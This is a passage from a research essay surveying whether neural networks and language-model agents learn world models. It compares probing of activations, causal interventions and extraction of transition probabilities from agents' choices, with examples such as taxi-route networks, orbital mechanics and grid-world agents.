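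Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, still far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because the model might instead have learned regions that don't follow national borders.

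Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that tracked place or time. When they held one time neuron at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared, so it uses at least some of this information. But a list of coordinates doesn't describe the effects of any action, and Gurnee and Tegmark say it isn't a dynamic causal model.

More recent work tests models on facts they have just been given and can't have memorized in training. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Models with more than about ten billion adjustable weights could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, even when the names were random strings of letters.

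The experimenters then replaced the models' activity at "Beth" with the activity at "Eve" from a similar statement about another family. The models answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, although these relationships appeared in no text they were given. The models evidently represent the structure of a family separately from the names and use it to answer questions. However, they mostly stored links between pairs of people and combined them when a question required it, instead of working out the whole family in advance.

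### Two routes to the same corner

A model could get every link right and still combine them inconsistently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that the usual test, whether a network's next move is legal, can miss such inconsistency completely. For example, players in a game might drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

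They propose two better tests for worlds with finitely many states and no randomness. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after only one of them, and the network should allow it only there. A network "allows" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a small threshold, here 1%.

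The compression score is the share of pairs leading to the same state for which the network passes the first test. For different states, the main score is

distinction recall = (separating continuations that the network gets right) / (all separating continuations)

where a separating continuation is a sequence that is possible from the first state but becomes impossible from the second at its last step.

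Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each set of directions began with the ride's origin and destination. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after randomly changing the streets' lengths, and a third on random walks.

| Training rides | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction recall |
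|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three networks gave valid routes for at least 96% of new trips, and the first found the shortest route for 97%. But even the random-walk network failed the compression test for half of the states.

The experimenters also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's directions implied. They asked it for 6,400 routes and added a street whenever a route required one. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors don't explain this, because when the experimenters added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the map they recovered was much closer to the real one.

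Detours greatly reduced the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the share fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. Detours affected the random-walk network much less, and 51% of its routes were still valid when the chance was 75%.

Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in eight general language models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two partial sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it should have accepted the same further clues after either set, and it did so only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models did so 53% of the time. These models are now old, but the result shows that a model can solve every complete puzzle and still judge incomplete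 ones inconsistently.

### A good map and a lost taxi

The random-walk network had a much better map than its directions suggested. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's activity, each with at least 90% accuracy. A probe given the activity for an intersection and a legal turn found the correct next intersection 89% of the time, even for intersections left out of the probe's training.

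They also tested whether the network used this map by editing its activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position in most trials.

The network made illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. On long rides, when the taxi was still far from its destination, the pattern for its current intersection weakened, and the pattern for another intersection could replace it. Training had included few such rides. The median trip in the map-drawing test was 32 turns long, whereas a typical training ride began nine turns from its destination.

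When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence for their explanation, though at 0.69 the network still failed many of the compression tests. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had the right intersection at the end of both routes. A network that gives incoherent directions may therefore still have a coherent map.

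The shortest-route network found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, but its activity identified only 13% of intersections accurately, and the probe found the correct next intersection 24% of the time. The network did represent the direction of the destination, and changing that direction in its activity steered the taxi. It therefore succeeded at a large and varied set of ordinary goals despite having a poor internal map. Random walks probably taught the map better because they include wrong turnings and unusual approaches to each intersection.

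### Kepler or Newton?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a network has learned in another way. They train it further on a few examples of a new task, then look at how it answers the remaining cases. If the right answers depend only on the state of the world, a network that has learned that state should give similar answers for similar states.

Their main example is planetary motion. Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicts where a planet will be. Newton explained the ellipses with a force between the sun and the planet:

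F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's account also answers questions that have nothing to do with ellipses.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict gravitational force and searched for the simplest formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different, incorrect formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that depended only on the mass of a single body. The same search recovered Newton's law when applied to the predictions of a simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities.

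The experimenters also tested three language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model could have learned Newton's law and still failed to identify that it applied.

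The failure on orbits seems to depend on details of the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that this network had learned only a distorted map of space. When they gave a network ordinary numbers instead and added noise to its training data to make the network more stable, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the last few positions, it represented Newton's forces.

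Both of Liu and colleagues' networks have a coherent model, one of the ellipse that an orbit follows and the other of the force that produces it. An ellipse is enough to predict an orbit, so accurate predictions can't show which model a network has learned, but a question about force can.

The 2025 tests also included Othello. After further training on a few examples, networks often gave the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on legal moves rather than the board, which seems too strong. Their Othello transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, learned to tell which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without earlier training on the game. The legal moves alone don't give the number of discs, so the earlier training had evidently taught it something about the board.

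### Tests of current models

Newer language models are still much better at describing a scene than at acting in it. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) tests vision-language models on local geometry, scene reconstruction and navigation. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 59.5, but succeeded in only 30.3% of the navigation trials. Models were also consistently better at recovering how objects were arranged than the actual distances between them, which a navigator needs. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for written descriptions, where all 13 models did much worse on active tasks than on static ones.

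Poor navigation could mean that a model misrepresents the scene or that it acts badly on a good representation. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid. At each step it read a text version of the whole grid, reasoned in words and chose one of four directions.

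Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is how much less valuable the chosen action is than the best one, given those beliefs. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, although the probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it.

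Missing information can't easily explain these examples, but the average gap is less reliable. The estimated values predicted only 29% of the agent's unseen actions before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the gap may therefore come from wrong estimates of what the agent values.

An agent can perform poorly even when its model of the world is perfect. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model wrote explicit transition models for small grid worlds from records of actions and observations. In a world of four rooms, many of these models were exact. The agents that planned with them earned a return of only 0.049, when the best possible was 0.639, because they were bad at tracking their position and planning within a limited budget.

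Language models can also be trained to simulate environments. *From Word to World* (2025) trained them to predict the next state of text-based worlds and found that they could keep track of the state over long interactions if their training covered enough of the relevant behaviour. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model that simulates seven kinds of environment for agents, including software engineering. Its introduction cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues as proof that general agents need world models. But training a model to be a simulator tells us little about whether other agents have learned a world model from doing their tasks.

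Nobody seems to have published results from running the extraction procedure on a language-model agent. Okcu and colleagues inferred an agent's values from its choices, but they already had the transition function. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) comes closer, since it gives language models a goal and a starting state and lets them plan. It then stops the plan at a random step and records the network's activity and the probability the network gives to each possible next action. Unlike extraction, this method relies on access to the network's internals.

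### What a day of software work reveals

Language-model agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some of the extraction theorem's conditions fit this work well. The agent pursues goals that people give it, can choose among many actions and must complete many steps in order. Lu and colleagues note that many tasks stated in ordinary language amount to rules about what must happen when, as do the theorem's goals.

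*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formally describes such agents as seeing only part of the state and sampling their reasoning before acting, which makes their choices partly random. Both features depart from the original theorem, but Cifuentes's version allows them as long as the failure rate is below a half.

Other conditions of the proof fit badly. An agent can usually restore an old version of its code, but it can't take back an email or recover a deleted database that has no backup, so it can't get from every state to every other. Its world also changes while it works, because colleagues edit the same files and libraries receive updates. And the agent has a limited budget, whereas the proof depends on goals without a deadline.

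The larger problem is that ordinary software tasks don't include the bets in the proof. An agent can finish 80% of a set of these tasks, and so have an average failure rate of at most 0.2, without revealing how likely a given step is to fail. Suppose one task involves a server request that fails three times in ten. An agent that repeats the request until it works will finish the task, and would also finish it if the request failed one time in a hundred. The observer therefore learns nothing about the probability from the agent's success, as with the three-tile robot's success at eventually reaching C.

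An observer could set a suitable bet by giving the agent these alternatives:

- Edit the log file now, and then have at most k of the next ten requests fail.
- Edit the settings file now, and then have more than k of the next ten requests fail.

If the agent was good at such bets, the value of k at which it switched would reveal the failure rate of the request. A record of finished programs gives some reason to expect the agent to be good at them, because a good engineer has to judge which steps are likely to fail, but the record doesn't test whether it is.

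Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a language model coding tasks with several parts. A few of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, encoded the next sub-goal. When the researchers copied this activity into a task in another programming language, the model carried out the same operation with different code. The model therefore represents what it will do next and acts on that representation, but the experiment doesn't show that it predicts the results of its actions.

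### Where the agent ends

Van Duijn and colleagues define a software agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that prompts the model, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, argue that evaluators should measure the agent's whole run, including its memory and tools. The extraction theorem can be applied to the whole agent, because it treats anything that turns a goal and a history into an action as a policy. But the world model an observer extracts then belongs to the whole agent and may not be in the language model itself.

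For example, the agent might keep a file of notes that says "this request fails about 30% of the time". Its bets would reveal the 30% figure even if the network had no information about the server before reading the file. Extraction is hardly necessary here, since the observer could open the file. They could also edit the figure to 80% and see whether the agent's choices changed, which is much easier than editing a network's activity. Upreti and colleagues recommend keeping parts of an agent's world model outside the network, partly because developers can then inspect them.

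Tools make the boundary between agent and world harder to draw. Suppose the agent can send the request a hundred times on a test copy of the server before it commits. If the test copy counts as part of the agent, the agent can win the bet with information it didn't have when it received the goal. If the test copy counts as part of the world, the first test request is the agent's first action, so the agent has already lost, because both alternatives require it to edit a file first.

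Retries can also make an agent look more competent without adding to what the network has learned about the world. If an agent has a 40% chance of finishing a task and gets three independent attempts, with a reliable check after each, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78. When the best possible chance is 1, its failure rate falls from 0.6 to 0.22, below the limit of a half in Cifuentes's theorem.

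Unlimited retries would make extraction from the bets themselves impossible. If the harness restored the whole environment after every failure, an agent that had chosen the less likely alternative could keep retrying until it succeeded. Its first choice would no longer affect whether it reached the goal, so an observer could learn nothing from that choice.

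## Which is better evidence of a world model, behaviour or probing?

Behaviour and probing support opposite conclusions about the taxi network. Its directions implied an incoherent street map, but probes found a good map inside the network. The table compares probing with extraction, the most developed way of inferring a model from behaviour.

| | Extraction from choices | Probing of activations |
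|---|---|---|
| What is recovered | Transition probabilities | Usually the present state |
| Access needed | The agent's choices under goals that the observer sets | The agent's internal activity, with correct labels for it |
| Main assumption | The agent is competent at those goals | The information is in a form the probe can read |
| Who lists the states | The observer, when writing the goals | The observer, when labelling the examples |
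| Guarantee | A bound on the error | None, only accuracy on new examples |
| What it can miss | Knowledge that the agent plans badly with | Knowledge in too complicated a form |
| What it can wrongly suggest | A working model, where there are only stored answers | That the agent uses what the probe reads |

Richens and colleagues call extraction "unsupervised" because its only input is the policy. The observer indeed never supplies the probabilities, but somebody still has to list the states before writing any goals. They also point out that with a probe, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both. Extraction also works when an agent's weights are secret, whereas a probe is trained on one network and may need retraining if the network or its environment changes.

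The better method depends on the claim. If the theorem's conditions hold, extraction from behaviour is better evidence that an agent encodes the dynamics of its world, because probes seldom test for dynamics and come with no error bound. Choices alone are poor evidence that some part of the agent represents the world, since a lookup table can make the same choices.

### From choices to activations

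Richens and colleagues' step from an agent's policy to its activations holds, as the lookup table showed, only for the activations under many goals taken together. Writing the step out shows why a simple probe may still miss the information. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the activity at some layer under each goal, c the rest of the network, which turns activity into an action, and E the extraction procedure. Then

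estimate = E(c(h₁), c(h₂), …)

The right-hand side is a function of the activity, so the activity must contain the information. But this function includes the rest of the network, which may be very complicated, whereas a linear probe is simple and normally reads the activity under only one goal.

A linear probe could succeed if it read the network's final choices under all the thresholds at once, because Nayebi's estimate is a linear calculation on those choices. But the probe would then be doing extraction, and it would work equally well on a lookup table.

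Probing for dynamics also requires labels that vary. The three-tile robot's position changes from step to step, but its chance of getting from A to B is always 0.7. A probe that output 0.7 every time, whatever the activity, would always be correct. Experimenters therefore need many transitions with different probabilities, and must test the probe on transitions not used to train it.

If the probe fails, the information may be missing or, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the probe may not be expressive enough. Using a more powerful probe doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues observe that when only an extremely complex function can recover a feature, we learn that the input contained the information and the network preserved it, but little about what the network computed.

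### Knowledge that goes to waste

If a three-tile robot always makes the worse bet, Nayebi's observer infers the wrong probability. But if the fault is in the robot's planner, the robot may still have stored the correct probability, 0.7, and a probe might detect it.

Language models similarly seem not to use all of their knowledge. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three models play repeated games with two actions against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. Linear probes estimated that probability from the models' activity just before each choice. Acting on the probes' estimates would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B got 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play, and acting on the estimates would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

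The probes may have read little more than a tally of past moves, which weakens the result as evidence of hidden understanding. A linear predictor that Sobotka and colleagues trained directly on the information in the prompt estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probes did. The same predictor was near chance on harder questions, such as which of two types the opponent belonged to, so for those the models had evidently computed something beyond a tally of moves. But the payoff comparison didn't use those questions. The models also played worse than their stated beliefs would have allowed, and that finding doesn't depend on a probe.

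*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a starker example. When a language model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates, a linear probe on its final layer found the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Probing can also lead us to overestimate a system. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares learned world models by how often a planner using them succeeds at a simulated pushing task. Linear probes recovered the present state about equally well from four of the models (R² of 0.89 or 0.90), but the planner's success rate ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The probes did identify a fifth model whose internal states had collapsed, and the planner succeeded only 2% of the time with that model. A good probe score therefore rules out a gross failure to represent the scene, but it is weak evidence that the model helps a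 planner choose actions.

A probe may also rely on different features from those that drive behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activity into simpler features while the model judges whether statements are true. Many features that influenced a truth probe had little influence on the model's answer, though some influenced both.

Interventions can correct this error, but they can mislead too. By the middle layers of the vision networks that count objects, probes could read the count with over 90% accuracy from a token that summarizes the image. But replacing the token's activity changed the answer only when it was done in the final layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* tentatively suggests that in the middle layers the network is still writing new information into the token, which would overwrite the edit. An experimenter who tried only those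 layers would wrongly conclude that the network never uses the token.

### Are interventions circular?

In an intervention, experimenters edit a representation and check that the agent's behaviour changes as if the world had changed. In a footnote, Richens and colleagues raise the more basic objection that this amounts to assuming that the agent copes well with interventions. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that does so must already have a causal model, so using such edits to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning.

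There seems to be no published reply, but the charge is weaker than it looks, because experimenters can check whether behaviour changes to match an edit instead of assuming that it will. Sometimes it doesn't, as when edits to the Sokoban agent's own planned path usually failed to redirect it. If consistent behaviour implies a model, then observing it is evidence of a model. The extraction theorem has the same form, with competence in place of consistency. Richens and colleagues defend their assumption of competence by pointing out that we can measure it, and we can measure consistency too.

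Richens and Everitt's theorem also requires good decisions under a very large family of changes to the world. An experimenter who edits a network changes only the network, and usually tries only a few kinds of edit. An agent can respond to those edits as expected without having a causal model. Suppose the three-tile robot keeps its position in a memory cell and follows the rule "forward on A and B, back on C". If someone changes the cell from 0 to 2 while the robot is on A, it will go back, as though it were on C. The edit shows that the robot represents its position and uses it, but the rule contains no prediction of what either action will do.

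Evidence from interventions risks being circular if the result decides what counts as an intervention. If an experimenter says that an edit "moved the robot to C" only when the robot then behaves as though it were there, no result can count against the claim. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that several appealing requirements for interpreting actions as interventions together lead to this kind of circularity. It also sets out five interpretations that avoid it and make falsifiable predictions.

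Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how much an experimenter's own choices can contribute to a result. To test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, researchers look for an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activity into separate parts, one for each of the algorithm's variables. They replace one part with its value from another input, reverse the map, and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, some map will match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, such edits worked 100% of the time on language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task at all, so the success evidently came from the map.

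Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but networks may store some information in other ways, which a linear map would miss. Experimenters can therefore best answer the charge by keeping the probe simple, training it without reference to the behaviour they hope to change, and predicting the effect of each edit beforehand. The Othello experiments come close to this standard, since their probes were trained only to read the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the success of those probes and the effects of the edits as separate kinds of evidence.

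### Using both methods on one agent

No published study seems to apply both extraction from choices and probes for dynamics to the same agent. A good test would use a small world with known probabilities, such as the one with 20 states and 5 actions, and a network trained only by reward, without a built-in model. The experimenters would then take three steps:

1. Offer the agent bets on every transition, and estimate each probability from the threshold at which it switches.
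2. Record its activity under each bet, train a linear probe to predict the probabilities of three quarters of the transitions, and test it on the rest. Do the same with a copy of the network that has random weights.
3. Use the probe to push the activity for a transition from 0.7 towards 0.2, and see whether the switch in a bet on 100 tries moves from about 70 to about 20.

They should also mislead the agent about a few transitions that they leave out of the probe's training data. For example, an action that really works 70% of the time might work only 20% of the time during the agent's training. If both methods returned 20%, they would be tracking the agent's own estimate, because the real figure is 70% and the probe was never trained on a label for that transition.

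For the other transitions, the results could combine in several ways:

- If both methods recover the probabilities and the edits move the switches, the agent represents the dynamics and uses them, at least for bets.
- If both recover the probabilities but the edits do nothing, the agent may rely on another copy of the information, or the experimenters may have edited the wrong layer.
- If only extraction works, the agent has the information, perhaps as a table of answers or in a separate code for each transition.
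- If only the probe works, the agent may be betting badly with what it knows, or its bets may not depend on that information. Edits that shift its bets in a regular way would favour the first explanation.
- If neither works, the agent may know nothing about the dynamics, but a bad planner with tangled knowledge would give the same result.

To tell bad planning from ignorance, the experimenters should compare the agent with a perfect planner that has learned only from the agent's own experience. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of language-model agents on long series of decisions, warns against using a reference policy that can see facts hidden from the agent, because the agent's shortfall then mixes what it didn't know with what it knew and failed to act on.

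Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come close to this design. They had gpt-oss-20b move step by step to a goal on text grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. A nonlinear probe of the model's activity before it reasoned identified the contents of about 70% of squares, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. They then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were best on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid.

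Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the agent's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. They may be right, but the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. Open grids often have two good directions, so a wrong move can easily fit a slightly wrong map. In mazes without loops, where only one direction is right, the share of wrong moves that fitted the decoded map fell from 57.9% to 37.4%. Replacing activity in a single layer didn't change the agent's moves, but replacing it in every layer at once did. The researchers probed for the layout of the grid and the agent's plans, not for the grid's dynamics.

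Letcher and colleagues recovered dynamics from the scores that model-free agents assign to actions, rather than from their choices or activations, and compared the results with the true dynamics. Among agents with networks of different sizes that controlled a simulated arm, those that earned more reward had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This fits the idea that success requires a model but doesn't establish it, because network size could have improved both. The recovered models were also far more accurate than the scores they came from. Training pushes each score to agree with the scores of the states that follow, and the method relies on that agreement, which may be why it tolerates scores that are wrong overall.

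Two recovered models can agree with each other and both be wrong. The models recovered from their two MountainCar agents, one trained on positions and the other on velocities, were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Both agents might have learned the same mistake, or the recovery method might have introduced it. Running the method on exact scores, calculated from the true dynamics, would help to show which happened. If a probe found the same error, it would be harder to blame the recovery method, because the two methods have so little in common.
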